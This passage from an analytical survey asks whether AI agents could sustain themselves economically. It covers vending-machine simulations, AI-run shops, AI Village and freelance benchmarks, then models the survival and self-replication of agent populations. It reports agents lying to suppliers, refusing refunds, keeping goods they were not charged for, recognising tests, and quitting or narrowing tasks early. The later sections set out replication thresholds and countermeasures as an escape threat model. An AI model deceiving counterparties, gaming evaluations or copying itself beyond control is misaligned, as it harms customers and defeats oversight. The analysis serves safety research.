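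The agents' first ideas were good too, and resembled the ones the researchers had started with. The trouble began after a setback. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches on small, artificial tests and rejected them all within fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

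Neither agent's own AI reviewer recommended acceptance in any of fifteen rounds, and the reviews contained many of the objections that the authors later raised, including that an agent had picked its test cases by hand. But the reviews mixed these objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both agents also gave too much weight to praise from one outside tool that was much more lenient than the others.

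An agent's judgment can fail even when it has the right objection available, because it doesn't see that this objection matters more than the rest. Kirgis and colleagues connect this to an old weakness of language models, which tend not to question the premise of a request and still fall for trick questions.

Other failures had less to do with judgment. Both papers broke a page limit that the agents had been told about, which would have disqualified them at the conference. Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours early although its own reviewer had just rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from people, who work far more slowly. This poor budgeting might be the study's most worrying result for an agent that had to live within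 its income.

A rerun of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, produced a paper with most of the same faults. This agent found real data to test its ideas on, which the first agent had barely used. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing when it finished experimenting. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold after some trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, the same mistake the research agents made.

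The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit a paper, so the TabPFN agent could not just report that it had failed. Most importantly, nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days. The original researchers spent months on their papers, so the results show that agents fall short of a good conference paper but not whether they fall short of a person working under the same limits.

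The contrast with other work is still hard to dismiss. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a similar scaffold could build and release an iPhone app without help. Over two years, models had also become much better at reproducing published research, where the answer already exists.

### Obstacles that no one prepared the agent for

An obstacle can be hard because it is new, even when it is easy to check whether the agent has overcome it. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to isolate this difficulty. It puts an agent in a small interactive environment, similar to a simple video game, where the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments.

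At the launch in March, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. In September, less than six months later, the foundation reported a score of 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The March result was therefore not proof that language models cannot cope with unfamiliar situations.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The model was the same, so the harness accounted for the 37-point difference. For this kind of novelty, then, much of the gap was due to engineering.

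The ARC-AGI-3 result is much less informative about obstacles in the world. In a game, the agent sees the effect of each move at once and can try another. An agent whose bank application fails may never learn why, and a second attempt with different answers could look like fraud. The game environment is also small enough to explore and has a solution, whereas an agent whose supplier has stopped replying may face a problem that has none. Finally, the agent is already familiar with the kind of game, even though each game is new. Once a test becomes famous, companies can build practice games like it, and the score may then reflect skill at exploring small games more than a general ability to handle surprises.

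A test by Epoch AI, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, shows how uneven this ability can be. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly played a complex board game, with a notepad for what they had learned, and were no better after 30 games. These models are older than Astra, so the result doesn't contradict Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. But the board game required working out a strategy when a move's value becomes clear only much later, which ARC-AGI-3 mostly doesn't.

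### A separate ability or a late one

On one view, the same training should eventually produce judgment, once models are competent enough at the parts of a job to weigh them against each other. ARC-AGI-3 supports this view, since scores on it rose from almost nothing to well over half in two quarters. A smaller finding by Kirgis and colleagues also supports it, as their trial runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers than their final runs.

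The other view is that no amount of practice on checkable work produces judgment, so a model can become brilliant without becoming wise. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, a weakness he thought earlier models had overcome. He bases this on his own impressions and mostly negative user feedback, not on measurements. But if judgment only trailed behind general ability, it should not have got worse in a stronger model.

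Zvi also thinks that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which fits the arithmetic of a biased judge. Companies can't wait months to see how each decision turns out, so they will have to train judgment against some substitute, most likely another AI model, and the dispute depends on how good that substitute is. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer that could reliably recognise good research would allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected two bad papers, but they had no good paper to judge. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and a model can't learn from a reviewer that always gives the same verdict.

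The lack of judgment could turn out to be an engineering gap if AI graders become good enough, or something closer to a deep limitation if they keep accepting weak work. METR's philosophy test is relevant because it measures how well models grade arguments. If models matched people on that test but their own research designs still failed, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that judgment comes from good enough grading. If they caught up on both within one or two model generations, it would be hard to keep calling judgment a separate ability.

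Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. They disagree about why the agents fell short the first time. Some see a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others a habit of sticking to an early conclusion. These explanations call for different fixes. For example, a scaffold that forced an agent to start afresh every two days might fix the last problem without helping with the others.

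How much of this matters to a self-supporting agent depends on its work. One that fixes small programs for a fee could go for weeks without a hard decision, but sooner or later it would have to recognise that its line of work no longer paid and choose another. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents faced such a decision on the first day and carried on with what they were doing, when they still had most of their time and money left.

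## What happened when agents were left to run for weeks

The agents that wrote the two rejected papers each had one project and six days to finish it. An agent that supported itself would have to deal with the effects of its past decisions while making new ones, from month to month, which takes coherence, error recovery, learning and judgment together. Running a shop is a fairly simple way to test all four. *AutoVend* (2026), one of several recent tests of this kind, points out that most evaluations stop once a task or a sale is complete, although a seller's choices keep affecting its stock and cash.

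### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers on the web, order from them by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the price, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, so it had to keep anything older in notes.

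Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, though its worst run ended with $476. A person who played for five hours finished with $844. Every model failed in some runs. In its shortest run, Sonnet assumed goods had arrived before they had, so it failed to stock the machine. It wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant failure, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

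Even the better runs were not managed very well. Sonnet ordered new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and it wrote long daily summaries that it never reread. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than it started with. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, which suggests a longer context would not have prevented them.

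Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. It is harder because suppliers may overcharge, swap the goods or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds, but agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. In late September, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and the top ten models all finished above $7,300. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the latest results, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484.

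The best models therefore make a profit reliably, at least in the simulation. Andon Labs reports Astra's average over five runs with a margin of plus or minus $1,074. Even if that margin is the standard error of the average, single runs would typically differ from the average by only about 1,074 × √5 ≈ $2,400, so a loss would be very unlikely. The best models also no longer give up partway through. Andon Labs says they keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

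Agents still run the business far less well than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, nearly four times the best score, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Newer models do not always do better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, with $9,628. According to 新智元, it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. It had also recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it, so it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result.

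Qu and colleagues complained that evaluators lack tests that measure income and running costs together. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both. The last column shows the final balance minus the $500 starting money and the cost of model use.

| Model | Balance after a year | Cost of model use | Profit after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
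| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three could easily have covered their own inference costs. But the agent pays nothing to have cans carried from the storeroom to the machine. If a person did that three times a week for $40 a visit, it would cost $6,240 a year, about three-quarters of the money Opus 5.5 had left.

Competition cuts earnings as well. When Andon Labs put machines run by GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 at the same location, Sol's average balance fell to $10,530, about a quarter less than when it ran alone. A population of copies selling the same service would presumably have the same problem.

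Some of the money also came from conduct that real suppliers and customers might not tolerate for a year. Opus 5.5 lied about what its previous distributor had charged, and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Such conduct does not seem necessary for a high score, because Andon Labs says that Astra, which made more than either, never lied.

### Shops with real customers

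In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). The agent could keep notes, search the web, set prices and message customers (Willison, *Project Vend*). It lost money, had an identity crisis and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value (The Decoder, *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*).

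In the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent customer-management software, and opened shops in New York and London. It also added a second agent as chief executive, according to a short summary on the site AllMind. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The company kept changing the software throughout, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the models.

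An AI boss does not guarantee success. Futurism describes a similar trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Project Vend's second phase seems to have ended the constant losses, but The Decoder reports that the agent could still be manipulated and still made legal errors. Many of its customers worked for the company that had built it. They may have been more eager than ordinary shoppers to see what they could get away with, but the agent also never had to persuade strangers to visit.

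Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of physical businesses. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco store that an agent called Luna, built on Claude models, has run since April 2026. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off.

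Luna did worse at managing the people it had hired. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the problem went on for months until staff at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for existing policies. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue". The attendance policy existed the whole time, so this looks like the failure on the Continual-ARC puzzles, where agents stored information that was of little use to them later.

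By mid-September the store had made sales but no profit. A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm was not profitable after five months either, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report. In the summer its manager, an agent called Mona, noticed that some unsold pastries were being thrown away, so it stopped ordering all fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that doesn't spoil. A barista, Rubel Ali, said that groups came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left saying they would never return. Mona did not resume ordering fresh food, although Andon Labs had upgraded it to a newer OpenAI model.

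Mona's decision makes sense if the only aim is to cut waste. Lost customers were harder to notice than waste, because people who leave without buying anything don't appear in the sales records. Backlund and Petersson's simulation had the same problem. A poor choice of goods cut sales, but the morning report listed only what customers had bought.

### The AI Village

In the AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, agents pursue open-ended goals in public. Each has its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google workspace and access to a shared chat. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village began with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day, a 27-fold increase in daily agent-hours. The team sets a new goal every few weeks, and these have included creating a merchandise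 store and reducing global poverty.

AI Village's review of its first nine months, which covered 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was actually clicking in the wrong place. Unable to recover from this small error, it published a plea for help, and people eventually had to step in. Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal of an empty inbox by archiving every email, following its instructions literally but missing their point.

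Small obstacles could stop the whole group. According to an AI-written summary on the project's site, which AI Digest runs, the agents lost two full days during a week in August 2025 because only one of them could open a link to an online form. After a person found the right address, some of the agents could not type in the form.

In spring 2026 the AI Village team repeated an earlier charity fundraiser with the latest models, a similar number of hours and full autonomy. *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that the agents did more impressive work than the year before, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised less money. One reason the post gives is that AI agents are no longer a novelty, so a fundraiser run by them attracts less interest.

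The comparison is imperfect because the models, the amount of human involvement and the public's mood all changed at once. Later models were clearly better at making things, but they did not bring in more money. An agent that had to cover its costs would also depend on strangers choosing to pay it, and the first agents to try may do better than later ones because people are curious about them.

### Finished freelance jobs

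The Remote Labor Index gives agents jobs that people have already paid for, so the agents don't have to find customers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects in 23 fields of freelance work, including design, architecture, video animation and game development. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours, so the average project was worth $600 and took about 25 hours. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they consider the agent's work at least as good.

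When the index was released, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent, or about 39 projects, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise may come from the software around the models. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, says it paired the newer models with stronger scaffolding, as quoted by Human Progress.

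So Fable 5 produced acceptable work on dozens of projects that had defeated earlier agents, and still fell short on five out of six. Suppose that it accepted every job of this kind and clients paid only for acceptable work. It would earn

0.161 × $600 ≈ $97

per attempt on average, so it could cover its costs if an attempt cost less than that. Whether anyone would keep hiring it is another matter, because it would disappoint 84 per cent of its clients.

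The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do, such as winning the job, finding out what the client really wants and getting paid. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do these professions from end to end.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

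Agents look far more capable on software work that a good engineer has set up. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted fewer crashes caused by managing memory by hand. Working as the only engineer, he used Claude agents to port more than 535,000 lines in 11 days.

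Sumner planned much of this in advance. Willison (2026) describes trial runs, workflows that adapted during the work, and adversarial review, in which some agents look for faults in what others have written. The old version of Bun also showed exactly what the new one had to do. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* calls the job mechanical and driven by the test suite. So the agents had the fast, informative feedback that Rahman and colleagues found missing from command-line work, and Sumner had already made the hard decision about what was worth doing.

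Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the port. His employer benefits from a favorable account, but other people can check part of it. Willison looked inside the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer, found the names of 563 Rust files, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

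In a later example, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says that one of its engineers had Fable 5.2 build an experimental operating system from scratch. The model directed more than a thousand helper agents for eight days without a break, and the result boots on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. This is Anthropic's own account, and a prototype that boots may be far from reliable. Still, an agent that lost track of its goal could hardly have kept a thousand helpers working on one system for eight days.

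Agents can also persist and coordinate without supervision, as METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found among hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

### Help, safety and money that the trials supplied

The conditions of these trials weaken the evidence that agents can support themselves in software but not in shops. Those conditions don't all distort the results in the same direction.

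Human help can hide how dependent an agent is, as Karpathy warned about driverless cars. At Andon Market, people employ the workers, guarantee their pay and receive an alert when Luna breaks its rules. Andon Labs is open about this, but a headline about an AI boss firing somebody hides the fact that people had to remind the boss of its own policy. What matters most is whether the agent would ever have got past the obstacle by itself. If one week in ten brought an obstacle that only a person could clear, an agent alone would have a chance of

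0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.06

of lasting half a year, although a trial with helpers might run for years and look like a steady success. A count of the times people stepped in, and of how long the agent had been stuck by then, would say more about self-sustaining autonomy than the shop's profits do.

Running the test in a safe simulation has a less predictable effect. The suppliers are language models that never ask for proof of identity and can't sue, which makes the agent look more capable than it would with real suppliers. But Fable 5.2 acted timidly because it suspected a test. If it had believed the suppliers were real, it might have ordered in bulk, or it might have been more careful. Vending-Bench can't show which for a model that has read the paper describing the rules.

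Rent at Andon Market is $7,500 a month, and Luna's budget would cover it for 13 months even with no sales, so we can't tell from the store still being open whether it could survive on its earnings. Andon Labs had also decided that there would be a store, with a three-year lease and human staff. An agent looking for the easiest way to pay its own bills would more likely sell something it can make and deliver from a computer, with no rent or wages to pay, than open a shop in San Francisco. The unprofitable shops are weak evidence of how that would go.

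An agent might need to earn very little to cover its costs. GPT-6 Sol used $104 worth of computing in a simulated year of trading, and one average project from the Remote Labor Index would pay for more than five such years. Some agents already do acceptable work on one project in six. Yet in the money-making test that 80,000 Hours describes, the agent earned nothing on the real internet. It had to find something to sell and someone to buy it, which people had already done for the agents in Vending-Bench, Project Vend and the Remote Labor Index.

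## How reliable agents must be for a population to sustain itself

Most of these trials followed one agent and counted it as a failure if it went broke. A population of agents could constantly lose members and still last if the others replaced them quickly enough. The reliability each agent needs therefore depends on how well it repairs its mistakes and how easily it can copy itself. Nobody has measured these quantities for agents that live on their own earnings, so the numbers in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named test.

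### Long chains of steps

By the formula behind Karpathy's nines, an agent that gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake has a pⁿ chance of getting through n steps. An agent that makes 20 decisions a day makes 600 in a month. If it gets 99.9 per cent of them right, its chance of a faultless month is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Repair changes this a great deal. If the agent errs with probability ε and repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, its chance becomes

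(1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that errs ten times as often, on 1 per cent of steps, still has a 55 per cent chance of getting through the month if it repairs 90 per cent of its errors, and a 94 per cent chance if it repairs 99 per cent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also models how long an agent can carry an error before it does damage. At each step, a sound agent makes an error with probability e. An agent that is carrying an error recovers with probability c, fails for good with probability f, and otherwise goes on with the error in place. The average number of steps before it fails works out as

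(e + c + f) / (e × f)

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.03 for e and 0.05 for f, an agent that never recovers from errors lasts about 53 steps. An agent with a 50% chance of recovering at each step lasts about 387 steps, because only one error in eleven is fatal.

In tests, agents recovered much less often than that when nothing signalled the error, catching only about one such mistake in seven. Even when a check tells agents that they have failed, they recover less often on longer jobs. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), the share of failures that agents repaired within three further checks fell from 84 to 70 per cent as the workload grew about sixteenfold, so the share left unrepaired roughly doubled.

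*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also found that one error tends to follow another. For a given overall error rate, this leaves more runs with no errors at all, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

Agents can complete chains of real tasks far more often than the simple formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of short segments done separately, which predicts a 35 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row, but its actual success rate was 72.7 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the grading ignored mistakes in the middle of a chain unless later steps depended on them, which seems the right way to grade an agent trying to stay in business. Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, for example when their earlier edits damage the files, and *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) treats that shortfall as more informative than a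 low success rate alone.

### The growth factor

Now suppose that an agent survives a month with probability s, and that during the month it makes b attempts to copy itself, each of which succeeds with probability q. The growth factor, the average number of working agents it leaves at the end of the month, is

m = s + bq

The population grows on average if m is above 1, which requires q to exceed (1 − s)/b. With s = 0.9 and b = 2, the threshold is 0.05, so the population would still grow if agents failed at 94 per cent of their copying attempts.

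Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach the same threshold in a model of misaligned agents that gain access to computers and start more agents there. Their critical success rate is the share of agents lost in each period divided by the number of agents that a successful attempt adds. Copying a model's weights or restarting a system counts as an addition only if it results in another active system that can help add more. For self-supporting agents, a copy would also have to cover its own costs.

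A monthly survival rate of 0.9 requires a daily rate of about 0.9965, since 0.9965³⁰ ≈ 0.9. At 20 decisions a day, that allows roughly one fatal error in 5,700 decisions. The table shows how the copying requirement rises as agents become less reliable.

| Monthly survival | Decisions per fatal error | Copying success needed with 2 attempts a month | With 10 attempts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 59,700 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
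| 0.9 | 5,700 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 870 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 260 | 45% | 9% |

The last row is misleading because the formula lets an agent make all its copying attempts before it fails. This makes it appear that a population could sustain itself by copying often enough, even if nearly all its agents failed within a month. If only agents that survive the month can copy themselves, the growth factor is s(1 + bq). The requirement in the second row then rises only from 5 to 5.6 per cent. But with a survival rate of 0.1 and two attempts, the population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded.

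AISI's replication tests set a lower bar than the 5 per cent requirement. AISI counted a success rate of about 7 per cent per attempt as a pass, but it applied that standard to each of the four parts of the process separately. Staying on a computer for a long time belongs to s, while obtaining resources, copying the weights and setting up elsewhere belong to q. An agent that managed each of those last three 7 per cent of the time would complete a copy about once in 2,900 attempts. To reach 5 per cent overall, it would need to succeed at each about 37 per cent of the time.

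### Dying out by chance

The growth factor is an average, so a small population can die out even when the factor is above 1. Suppose each agent makes two independent copying attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of success, and its copies then replace it. It leaves two copies with probability 0.36, one with probability 0.48 and none with probability 0.16, which gives a growth factor of 1.2.

Let d be the chance that one founder's line eventually dies out. That happens if the founder leaves no copies, if it leaves one whose line dies out, or if it leaves two whose lines both die out:

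d = 0.16 + 0.48d + 0.36d²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 4/9, and the smaller is the answer. So a line that grows by a fifth in an average generation still has a 44 per cent chance of disappearing. With ten founders, all ten lines have to die out, and the chance of that is

(4/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003

*Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* gives the same result for dividing cells. The population's chance of dying out is the ratio of a cell's probability of dying to its probability of dividing, here 0.16/0.36, raised to the power of the number of founding cells.

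About a quarter of lines started by a single founder die out within the first two generations, which accounts for more than half of the risk that such a line ever dies out. A population that survived its first few generations would be unlikely to die out through bad luck alone.

The agents with a survival rate of 0.9 are in much the same position. If they make two attempts a month and each succeeds 10 per cent of the time, their growth factor is 1.1 and a single founder's line has about a 46 per cent chance of dying out. An evaluator who released one such agent in a test and saw its line end would therefore learn little about what twenty would do.

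### When copies fail together

The figure of 0.0003 depends on the ten founders succeeding or failing independently. Copies of one model share their weights, and probably their scaffold and suppliers, so an obstacle that stops one may stop them all. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, their chance of dying out would be 4/9, the same as for a single founder.

Partial sharing is enough to do serious damage. Suppose that each month there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that stops every copy at once, such as the company behind the model withdrawing it. The population's chance of lasting a year is then at most

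0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

whether it has ten members or ten thousand.

There is some evidence on how much language models' mistakes overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Across four sets of data, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.91, and for answers from different models it was between 0.37 and 0.60. If N answers have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

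N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one of the data sets, where the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59, thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65.

Running a population on several models would therefore help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base design, so the problem may grow as models improve. The work on estimation found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Both studied wrong answers to questions, which may not predict how often agents would go bankrupt together.

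These overlaps also limit what an agent can gain by checking its own work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that draws several answers for every step and accepts one only when it leads by a set number of votes. With two possible answers and a model that is wrong one time in ten, reaching a lead of eight would take about ten votes per step, and the system would complete a million steps without an error about 98 per cent of the time. This works only if the errors are independent, because when a model nearly always makes the same mistake, the vote will usually accept it.

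Voting among copies of an agent can remove random errors with little extra computation, at least in work that divides into small steps. The remaining errors are mostly ones that every copy makes.

### Costs, countermeasures and bad months

Copying attempts cost money whether or not they succeed. At a monthly survival rate of 0.9, each agent must on average create one new agent every ten months to keep the population steady. If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a new agent costs $2,000, so every agent needs a monthly surplus of $200 after paying its own costs. At a success rate of 50 per cent, it needs a surplus of only $20. An agent with no surplus can't pay for any attempts, so b is zero, m equals s, and the population shrinks however good the agents are at copying. The agent that earned nothing in four runs on the real internet would be in this position.

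A failed attempt can also endanger the agent that made it, for example if a payment company closes its account. In the population with a growth factor of 1.1, where each attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the growth factor would fall to about 0.95 if each failure had a 10 per cent chance of shutting down the parent. Agents that made more attempts to multiply would then die out faster.

People trying to stop the agents would not need to find all of them. With the same growth factor of 1.1, they could halt the growth by shutting down one in nine of the surviving agents each month or by halving the success rate of copying. They could also look for something the agents have in common, such as a supplier, and use it to make the copies fail together.

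The model treats the loss rate as fixed, as do Crawley and Tanaka, but they note that larger populations may be easier to detect. If so, a growing population would level off. Competition for customers would also slow it down, as it did when three vending agents shared a location.

Cooperation, by contrast, would make it easier for a population to sustain itself. Crawley and Tanaka assume that agents who pool their discoveries succeed more often as their numbers grow. In their example, agents in a group of 16 succeed 10 per cent of the time but need to succeed 20 per cent of the time to maintain their numbers, so the group dies out. The same agents would multiply in a group of more than about 463. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy theory, and it does not establish whether current agents are near such a threshold,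 but it does show why a test on a few agents could miss it.

Changing conditions are a further problem, because an average over good and bad months flatters the population. Suppose the growth factor is 1.5 in good months and 0.6 in bad ones, and the two are equally common. The average is 1.05, but one good month and one bad month together multiply the population by

1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

so it typically loses a tenth of its members every two months. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* studies populations that switch between two growth rates in this way, and argues, as its title states, that the typical growth rate is not a measure of the chance of survival either.

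A rare desert plant shows how large the effect can be. *Life-history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral* models a population whose yearly growth factor averages 1.09 but varies hugely between wet and dry years. The population still has a 47 per cent chance of falling below 200 plants, the study's threshold for extinction, within 50 years. For agents, the equivalent of a dry year might be a change in the price of computing or a new rule on who may open an account.

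### One agent or many

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether agents are nearly able to sustain themselves, because some picture a single agent and others a population. For a single agent making 20 decisions a day to have, for example, a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, it can make only about one fatal error in 69,000 decisions. A population can sustain itself with agents that have even odds of surviving a month, as long as each makes ten copying attempts with slightly more than a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt. Those agents can make a fatal error about every 870 decisions, roughly 80 times as often.

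Karpathy's standard, whether an employer would choose the agent over an intern, belongs to the first picture. An employer has one job to fill and is harmed by each failure, so average growth across a population doesn't help. The first picture also suits a bank or a customer, who sees only the agent they are dealing with. Researchers who study replication use the second picture, which makes present failure rates much less reassuring.

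The two pictures agree when copying is hard, because if q is close to zero, only the reliability of individual agents matters. They also agree when copies fail together, since a thousand agents that one event can stop are no safer than one. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard copying is and how often copies fail together, which nobody has measured well. People who expect populations to succeed tend to assume that copies are easy to make and fail independently. The first assumption is plausible for software, as Karpathy himself accepted, but the second is less so, because a bank that has just closed ten agents' accounts will probably examine the eleventh application more closely.

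Each agent still needs only modest reliability by engineering standards. A monthly survival rate of 0.9 amounts to about one fatal failure per 6,800 hours of running, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration's target for aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### What tests of reliability measure

That aviation target appears in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which proposes applying the methods of safety engineering to AI. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics in total. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same results, by similar means and with similar resources, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. Safety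 covers how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. One that fails all five scores 1, because a user would at least know what to expect. The metric therefore says nothing about ability, which is the purpose of separating the two.

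Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, the latest in mid-2026, on one benchmark of general research tasks and another of simulated customer service. They ran each task five times. Accuracy rose quickly over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little, and it barely changed on the research tasks. Agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average accuracy more closely, but on the research tasks they were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Recent models also broke rules less often, and the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

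*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers some evidence that consistency improves with accuracy. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the more accurate agents in a small sample were also more consistent. But they were badly underconfident, stating an average confidence of 32 per cent while succeeding 93 per cent of the time. An agent that used such estimates to choose its jobs would turn down a lot of work it could do.

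The newest evidence on consistency comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 models 100 everyday computer tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The tasks were based on more than 10 million requests to AI assistants. Each model worked in up to five scaffolds at three levels of effort and tried each task three times under identical conditions, totaling 53,100 runs in November 2026.

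GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, at 62.5 per cent of attempts. It succeeded at least once in three tries on 75.1 per cent of tasks, and all three times on 48.8 per cent. Across all the models, the corresponding rates were 44.4, 61.2 and 28.2 per cent. Astra's 48.8 per cent is an average over the five scaffolds, and in three of them Astra succeeded all three times on slightly more than half of the tasks.

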